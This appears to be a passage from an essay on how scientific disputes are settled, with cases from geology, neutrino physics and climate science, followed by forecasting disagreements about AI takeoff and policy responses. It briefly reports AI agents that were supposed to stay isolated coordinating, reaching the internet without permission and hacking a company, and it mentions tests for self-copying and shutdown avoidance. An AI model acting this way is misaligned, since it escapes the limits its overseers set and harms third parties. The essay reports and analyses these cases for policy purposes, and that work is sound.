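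If the sea floor were fixed, there would be no reason to expect the stripes to form a mirror image, let alone one that matches the dates of lava on land. The stripes were therefore far more likely if the sea floor moved than if it didn't, and sunken land bridges didn't change that. The stripes didn't explain what force moves the continents, but good evidence that the sea floor moves is also evidence that something can move it. Most geologists accepted drift within a few years. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who had argued for decades that drift was physically impossible, rejected it until his death in 1989.

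### Solar neutrinos: counting all the types

Nuclear reactions in the Sun produce neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. From the late 1960s, detectors kept finding far fewer than models of the Sun predicted, in some cases only about a third as many. Either the models were wrong or something happened to the neutrinos on the way. Neutrinos come in three types, and the Sun makes only electron neutrinos. The detectors responded only or mainly to that type, so if some neutrinos changed type before reaching the Earth, the detectors would have missed most of those.

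More measurements of the same kind couldn't settle the dispute, because both explanations predicted a shortage of electron neutrinos. This failure of identification lasted for more than thirty years.

The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, 2 km underground in a Canadian nickel mine, used 1,000 tonnes of heavy water to solve the solar neutrino problem. In heavy water, each hydrogen nucleus has an extra neutron. An electron neutrino can turn that neutron into a proton, which the other types from the Sun can't do. But a neutrino of any type can break the nucleus apart and release the neutron. By counting the two reactions separately, the physicists could measure both the number of electron neutrinos and the total for all types.

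Suppose a solar model predicts 100 neutrinos and the detector finds 35 electron neutrinos. If the model is wrong and neutrinos don't change type, the total across all types will also be 35. If the model is right and they do change type, the total will be 100. In an October 2001 paper, *Neutrino Observations from the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory*, the team called this kind of comparison a possible "smoking gun" before it had measured the total.

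*Direct Evidence for Neutrino Flavor Transformation from Neutral-Current Interactions* reported the result in 2002. Every second, about 3.4 million solar neutrinos of types other than electron neutrinos were passing through each square centimetre, a figure 5.3 standard errors above zero. The total across all types agreed with the solar model. According to *Sudbury Neutrino Observatory Results*, about two thirds of the Sun's electron neutrinos had changed type.

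Only the result that actually occurred could have settled the dispute so cleanly. A total of 35 would not have proved the solar model wrong, because the neutrinos might have changed into a "sterile" type that no detector responds to. The first analysis also assumed that the change of type didn't distort the neutrinos' energies. Poon's *Solving the Solar Neutrino Problem 2 km Underground* reports that the team later dissolved salt in the heavy water, which let it measure the total without that assumption.

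No sizable camp seems to have held out. It probably helped that the result vindicated both the people who had built the solar models and those who had measured the shortage, since each group had suspected the other of a mistake.

### Climate sensitivity: several weak constraints

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth eventually warms if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 1979 a committee led by Jule Charney put it at 1.5–4.5°C, based largely on two early climate models. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) still gave the same range, which it judged at least 66% likely to contain the true value.

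The estimated range for climate sensitivity did not change for 34 years, although a great deal of evidence arrived. *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* (Sherwood and Forest, 2024) gives part of the reason. Estimates based on warming since the 19th century tended to be lower than those from ancient climates and from models. The IPCC reviews research but is not allowed to do its own, so it couldn't easily combine these estimates. Researchers also used different definitions of climate sensitivity, which made some estimates look further apart than they were.

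*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) used one definition of climate sensitivity and estimated how probable all the evidence would be for each possible value. The evidence came from the warming since the 19th century, cold and warm climates of the distant past, and the physics of processes such as cloud formation. Because the likelihood ratios of independent evidence multiply, the three lines together could count strongly against a value that none of them excluded alone. The resulting likely range was 2.6–3.9°C, less than half as wide as before.

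They also repeated the calculation with parts of the evidence missing:

| Evidence left out | Likely (66%) range |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6–3.9°C |
| Physical processes | 2.4–4.1°C |
| Warming since the 19th century | 2.3–3.7°C |
| Cold climates of the past | 2.6–4.1°C |
| Warm climates of the past | 2.5–4.0°C |
| All climates of the distant past | 2.6–4.6°C |

The low end of the estimated range never falls below 2.3°C, so the case against a low climate sensitivity doesn't depend on any one line of evidence. The high end is less secure, rising to 4.5°C if the calculation starts by treating all values up to 20°C as about equally likely, and to 5.2°C if it also leaves out the evidence from physical processes.

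All of this assumes the lines of evidence are largely independent. Sherwood and colleagues looked for errors that could affect several lines at once. The most worrying concerns the uneven warming of the oceans, which affects how clouds form. If this pattern is a lasting response to carbon dioxide, the estimates from physical processes and from recent warming would both be too high. They calculated that allowing for this would widen the 90% range based on those two lines alone from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C, a fairly small change. Some other shared errors would push two lines in opposite directions and partly cancel.

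The IPCC adopted a similar range in 2021, but people have challenged it from both sides. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Hansen and Kharecha, 6 August 2025) put the probability that climate sensitivity is substantially above 3°C at over 99%. A week later, Lewis's *Comment* on Sherwood and Forest's article (2025) defended a likely range of 1.75–2.7°C.

Sherwood and Forest had attributed that low range mainly to selective choices about recent warming. Lewis seems to be right on this point, since undoing those choices would raise the middle estimate by less than 0.05°C. Lewis also alleges outright errors in the 2020 method, but correcting them and changing the starting assumptions raised the estimate slightly. The reduction comes from many other revisions. Lewis regards nearly all of them as uncontroversial, and every group of them lowers the estimate. That could happen if the 2020 study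 consistently erred in one direction, or if Lewis looked harder for errors in that direction.

New satellite evidence mostly points to the middle or upper part of the range for climate sensitivity. *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity* (Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen, 2026) found that models with a sensitivity of 3–5°C best matched the amount of extra energy the Earth is absorbing. *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* (Zhou, Dou and colleagues, 2026) used satellite measurements of ice in clouds to get a likely range of 2.5–3.7°C, though the relationship it relied on comes from only eight models. *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studied a related quantity, the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. Its estimate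 of 1.9–2.6°C is towards or above the top of earlier estimates, and it concluded that natural fluctuations had made those too low.

This dispute has narrowed but hasn't ended. Even Lewis's 90% range starts at 1.55°C, just above the bottom of Charney's range, so hardly anyone in this debate still defends the lowest values. The upper limit is still much less certain.

### What ended them?

In each case, researchers gathered evidence that was much more probable under one view than under the others, but they did so in different ways. The smoking dispute required no new instrument because the effect was so large that researchers only had to count deaths for long enough and work out what a rival cause would have to be like. The disputes over continental drift and solar neutrinos depended on new measurements that worked the same way whichever theory was true. Progress on climate sensitivity came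 from combining lines of evidence with different weaknesses, and no single observation was decisive.

These advantages don't guarantee that a dispute will end. Astronomers have excellent new telescopes and several methods with different weaknesses, but they still disagree about the Hubble constant. The dispute resembles the solar neutrino problem before Sudbury, with a well-measured gap and two possible causes. Astronomers still lack a measurement precise enough to show which cause is responsible, as the heavy water measurements did at Sudbury.

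### Is the pattern visible only in hindsight?

Explanations of why these disputes ended rely to some extent on hindsight. Someone in 1930 could have pointed out that continental drift already had several independent lines of evidence, including coastlines, fossils and rock formations, and predicted that the dispute would soon end. It went on for more than thirty years. We can now see that adding more fossils didn't help much because a land bridge could explain every one of them, but that was harder to see when land bridges were respectable geology. And if epidemiologists still differ over whether Cornfield's inequality or the rise in lung cancer defeated Fisher's theory, then even knowing the outcome of a dispute doesn't tell us exactly which evidence settled it.

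These are also four disputes in which researchers made progress, so they can't show how often others had the same advantages and stayed open.

But people at the time could see some of what was needed. Vine and Matthews published their test three years before the best data arrived, and the Sudbury team designed its detector to answer the question in dispute. In the smoking debate, Korteweg wrote in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations* (1956) that a mathematical proof would never be possible. Korteweg thought that action against smoking required strong signs that smoking was an important cause, and that some other main cause had to be highly improbable. Every failed attempt to blame something else, Korteweg argued, made the second requirement easier to meet. Three years later, Cornfield and colleagues quantified that requirement.

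Nobody in 1955 could have known when a ship would record the right stripes. Conditions drawn from these cases are therefore better for finding out what a dispute lacks than for predicting when it will end. For any open dispute, one can ask:

- Do the two sides mean the same thing by the quantity they disagree about?
- Has anyone calculated how strong the rival explanation would have to be, and is that strength implausible?
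- Is there a feasible observation for which the two sides expect different results, and have they both committed themselves in advance?
- Can both sides trust the instrument without first accepting the theory in dispute?
- Would the conclusion survive if researchers threw out any one line of evidence, and do the remaining lines have different weaknesses?

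## What could settle the takeoff dispute, and can decisions wait?

Several groups have looked for observations that the takeoff camps predict differently and that would change minds on both sides. They have found very few.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants disagreed about how likely AI is, by 2100, to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the result.

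Eleven of the 22 participants were worried about AI. All eleven were experts in the field, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The eleven sceptics were two experts and nine "superforecasters", people with proven records in forecasting. For eight weeks both groups read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates.

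The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Even that movement was only partly due to the arguments, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the estimates moved so little.

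The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The median pair of participants disagreed by 22.7 percentage points, and learning the answer should narrow that to 21.48 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

A made-up example shows why answering one question narrows the gap so little. Suppose a concerned person at 25% would move to 27% if evaluators found the abilities and to 22% if they didn't, while a sceptic at 1% would move to 3% or to 0.5%. These numbers are consistent only if the concerned person gives the finding a 60% chance and the sceptic gives it 20%. If the true chance is 40%, the gap will shrink on average from 24 points to 22.5. If both had given the finding the same chance, and that chance was right, the gap wouldn't shrink on average, because each person's average estimate after the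 evidence would equal their current one. A good crux therefore requires people to disagree about what will happen soon. A bet requires this too, which is why Yudkowsky and Christiano had such trouble finding one.

AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities turned out to be weak cruxes. The strongest cruxes differed between the groups. The concerned group cared most about research on alignment, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or AI actually seeking power. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with each other, got onto the internet without permission and hacked the company Hugging Face. This is a real-world demonstration of the kind the sceptics asked for, though it doesn't quite match the finding in the best crux. It would be easy to ask the same 22 people what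 they think now.

A highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a change of mind among trusted peers would suggest that surprising evidence had come in. Relying on peers in this way is reasonable, but it could also keep a group's views from changing if everyone waits for someone else to change first.

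### Where the disagreement shrank

The two groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population or very low human well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The question changed both the period and the outcomes, so we can't tell how much each change narrowed the gap.

They also agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of their disagreement about catastrophe therefore seems to be about takeoff, which the sceptics expected to be very long.

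They also started from different precedents. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Eight weeks of discussion did little to change which precedent people found convincing. But there were only 22 participants, half of them recruited through one network, so the result doesn't show how such discussions usually go.

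### What larger panels show

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that collects monthly forecasts from over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The panel's experts and superforecasters mostly agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts of AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved.

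Experts' short-term forecasts have often been too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, although that was only five of 15 problems. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before that survey closed.

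Yet the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Someone can consistently hold both views if they think benchmark results are weak evidence about whether AI can do whole jobs. But after several forecasts that were too low, they should put more weight on earlier dates.

Track records don't show which group to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts from a 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

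Forecasters can also disagree even when their forecasts are similar. In the panel's comments on AI companies' valuations and data centres, some forecasters described a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue without more staff. The two groups may give the same number today but will react very differently if revenue falls short.

AI may make such forecasts much easier to produce. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that their skill is still unproven on some other types, including conditional questions. Cruxes are conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is *if* evaluators find a certain ability.

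### What two opposing camps agreed on

In November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, listed eleven points on which Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had worked on *AI 2027*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, had brought them together and written the first draft. The statement grew out of CSET's July 2025 workshop, where some of them had looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

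They agreed on what some possible observations would mean:

- **Strong AGI within a decade:** This is AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, including learning and adapting, but faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful. They also say that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.
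- **Top scores on nearly all of today's benchmarks by 2027 or 2028:** Everyone thought this possible, so it would favour neither side by much.
- **AI that still can't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029:** None of them would be very surprised by this either.

The two sides disagree about what benchmark scores mean. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI could beat people at benchmark versions of software engineering and still be unable to replace software engineers. The *AI 2027* group accepts that there is a gap between benchmarks and real work but thinks it is smaller, and treats some tests of AI research as important evidence of how close full automation is.

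The statement names no event that would clearly count against the *AI 2027* view, which would mostly lose support as years passed without strong AGI. At the time, both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035.

A year later, the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Unless Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their forecasts by as much, the two sides now have the near-term disagreement that participants couldn't find at the workshop. If one side puts the chance at 50% and the other at 5%, the arrival of such an AI before 2028 would favour the first side by 10 to 1, while its absence would favour the second by only 1.9 to 1.

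### Which evidence would help?

The signatories say they are working together on metrics that could distinguish their two futures before either arrives. Other people have proposed experiments, indicators and reporting rules, each of which would test a different assumption:

| Evidence | Assumption it would test | Who could collect it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to research teams' compute | Researchers can make up for a shortage of chips | AI companies, or a funder on a smaller scale | Whether this holds with a thousand times the labour |
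| Small experiments repeated at full scale | Cheap experiments show what works in the largest models | Companies that can spare a very large training run | Whether AI could learn to extrapolate better than people |
| Regular tests on open-ended research | Skill at easily checked work carries over to other work | Independent evaluators | How much AI progress depends on open-ended work |
| Records of what human researchers do | Progress keeps creating work that only people can do | AI companies | How long that will continue |
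| How much data AI needs to learn a new field | AI that excels at AI research will soon excel elsewhere | Evaluators and universities | How fast other industries would adopt it |
| Spending on staff, experiments and AI labour | r is above 1 | Governments or auditors, using company records | Which input caused past progress |

Ho and Whitfill proposed the first two because company records can't separate the effect of more staff from the effect of more chips. If a company randomly assigned compute budgets to its researchers, any lasting difference in what they discovered would come from the compute.

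The most useful trial for the question of an intelligence explosion would cut some teams' compute, because a team with a tenth of its usual chips has ten times as much labour per chip. How much the team's effective research input falls depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If the two have equal weight, it falls to 43% of normal at an elasticity of 2, to 32% at 1 and to 18% at 0.5. Erdil and Kokotajlo could write down their predictions before the trial.

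Such a trial could overstate or understate how much research depends on compute. It could overstate this because a team that loses its chips for a month has little time to reorganise. It could understate it because the team can still learn from better-equipped colleagues. Even an unbiased result would cover only a tenfold change in labour per chip, far less than an intelligence explosion would bring.

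The second experiment would test whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models, a question on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates led to opposite conclusions. Researchers could rank twenty new ideas using small training runs, publish the ranking, and then test the same ideas in a very large run. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and that more research might improve this. But few organisations can afford the large run, and they have commercial reasons to keep the result private. A university could test the ideas at medium scale, but it would have to make the disputed assumption that the ranking holds at full scale.

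Toner and colleagues arrange AI research tasks on a ladder with four rungs, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and setting a research strategy. They know of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and progress there may become visible only shortly before full automation, so they suggest measuring how fast AI climbs the lower ones. This is worth doing, but the rungs may be very unevenly spaced, so the pace on the lower rungs may not predict the pace higher up. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test the upper rungs more directly by regularly repeating their open-ended research evaluations with newer models and better supporting software.

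*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. One compares how people alone, AI alone, and people and AI together perform on the same research tasks. If AI did as well alone as with people, people would no longer be adding anything to those tasks. Another metric is the share of a company's research spending that goes to compute. That share might rise because AI is replacing staff or because the company is running bigger experiments, so interpreting it would also require records of how the company uses its chips.

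### Should companies have to report?

Companies hold most of this information and release it inconsistently. Toner and colleagues say this is because collecting it takes effort, some of it is commercially sensitive, and companies may prefer to publish figures that attract investors. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI used inside the companies or don't specify which indicators to report. They suggest standard reports to governments and outside auditors, including how much each company spends on people, compute for experiments, and running AI that does research. They also suggest considering inspectors based inside some companies, as American nuclear plants have.

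Mandatory reporting could backfire. Workshop participants with government experience said AI companies already share information informally, and that a legal duty might lead them to let lawyers decide what to share. A list of indicators written into law could also soon be out of date. Toner and colleagues therefore also suggest softer methods, such as informal requests and voluntary partnerships, and say companies could possibly give detailed confidential reports to government and general ones to the public.

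Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies could report confidentially, perhaps only as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but hide differences between companies. If one company relied far more on AI labour than its rivals, comparing their progress would be informative, but industry totals would make that impossible.

### How takeoff differs from the older disputes

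Researchers with enough chips can test parts of the takeoff dispute by running experiments on AI progress, whereas most of the dinosaur dispute could never be tested this way. The main question may also be settled by takeoff itself. If AI progress became a hundred times faster next year, few people would still deny that such a speedup was possible.

But that answer might come too late to be useful. Palaeontologists could wait until 1980 for the iridium evidence without any harm. Smoking is a closer comparison, because people died while scientists argued. Even then, a government that acted ten years late could still prevent most later deaths. Chan and colleagues warn that the opportunity to act may disappear once an intelligence explosion begins.

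Outsiders might also not know that a takeoff had begun. Astronomers on both sides of the Hubble dispute can study much the same sky, but AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret and has few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company.

Unlike theories about the asteroid, forecasts of takeoff can affect whether the event happens. A widely believed forecast of an explosion might lead governments to slow AI down or companies to race. The three participants who lowered their estimates after GPT-4 were responding to this kind of effect, since other people's worry had made them less worried.

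The AI Futures Project makes its forecasts conditional on nobody slowing down by much. That is sensible, but if somebody does slow down substantially, we will never learn whether the forecast was right. A slowdown is also most likely when the warning signs are strongest, so the forecasts that get tested will come disproportionately from times when the signs were weak. This would make people who forecast an intelligence explosion look less accurate than they are.

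### Preparing before the answer arrives

Someone can decide whether to prepare for an explosion without settling how likely it is. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if an explosion happened. It is worth taking if the probability of an explosion is above 5%. Erdil puts the probability over the next three years at 10–20% and Kokotajlo puts it at over 50%, so on these numbers both should support the measure. If it cost $6 billion, the threshold would be 30%, and only Kokotajlo should support it. More evidence about takeoff would help them decide on the $6 billion measure but would probably not change their decision on the $1 billion one.

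The calculation assumes that they agree about costs, harms and whether the measure would work, which they may not. It also leaves out the option of waiting, which has value if good evidence will arrive before the decision has to be made and the measure can still be put in place afterwards.

Chan and colleagues argue that many measures can't wait, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, and legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build. They add that AI may speed up some threats more than the defences against them. For example, it could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient.

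They want governments to get more information about AI research automation, develop ways to slow it if necessary, and write emergency plans for job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI. They acknowledge that slowing AI would delay its benefits, and that a government could abuse the power to do so, for instance by holding back every company except a favoured one. Planning how to use a power is much less open to abuse than creating it, so the case for acting immediately is stronger for gathering information and writing emergency plans than for developing ways to slow AI.

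Participants in CSET's workshop disagreed widely about how likely an explosion was, but they broadly agreed that one was possible and that this justified preparing now. Although the workshop's report did not settle on strong recommendations, it lists measures that people would be unlikely to regret, including "break-glass" plans for a sudden jump in AI's abilities and better defences against cyberattacks.

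### Resilience and reform

Kapoor and colleagues would put much more of the effort into resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to be widely available. If so, making one company's model safe or keeping it out of the wrong hands will not be enough, and society will need defences against other people's AI.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, including industry critics who focus on slowing AI down, often pay little attention to institutions. They also argue that people who want to protect existing institutions can end up blocking improvements, such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They want institutions to last while changing enough to absorb AI without collapsing or keeping its benefits out.

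This programme is attractive because it doesn't depend on one forecast. Regulators who can evaluate a new drug quickly and hospitals with secure computers are useful whether takeoff lasts one year or fifty. But it still requires choosing priorities, and some reforms take decades. If an explosion came in 2028, a reform due to finish in 2040 would not help much. In the joint statement, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland also say they expect controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. A government would therefore be betting on a slow takeoff if it invested only in resilience, and on a fast one if it invested only in ways to stop AI research.

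The two camps already agree on many policies. Both want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and no AI in autonomous control of critical systems. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one, even though Kapoor and Narayanan think bottlenecks would probably prevent it.

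### Commitments that wait for a sign

Governments could delay expensive measures until an agreed sign appears. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found the term vague and proposed a definition in August. Under that definition, governments would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to spreading existing AI through the economy, or to making further automation safer.

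IFP suggests that such thresholds could let opposing camps compromise. If a commitment would cost 10 units when triggered, someone who gives the trigger a 10% chance expects it to cost only 1, while someone who gives it a 60% chance expects it to cost 6 but is protected in the case they fear most. Neither has to persuade the other first.

They do have to agree on the sign. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses a red line that scientists have proposed, under which AI should not improve itself without human approval. It is still unclear what would count as meaningful approval. A manager could approve a thousand AI-designed experiments with one click without knowing what any of them does.

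A numerical threshold is clearer, but it requires choosing a measurement. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent index had shown no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A rule based on faster progress might have taken effect under one measure and not the other. Each camp will also want a trigger based on the kind of test it trusts. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion may think it will be too late to act by the time AI passes a test of research strategy.

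A threshold set low enough to give early warning will also cause false alarms. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an explosion is coming. A low threshold might be crossed in 90% of cases where an explosion is coming and 40% of cases where one isn't, so an explosion would follow only 36% of alarms. A high threshold might be crossed in 60% and 5% of those cases. An explosion would follow 75% of alarms, but the threshold would miss 40% of explosions. Two people who agree on all these figures can still choose different thresholds if one is more afraid of stopping useful research and the other of acting too late.

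A partial solution is to set several thresholds, with modest requirements at the first signs and more demanding ones for stronger evidence. A company that crossed the lowest threshold might only have to admit auditors and report more often. More frequent reports would matter because, if progress were ten times faster than today, a quarterly report would cover what now takes two and a half years.
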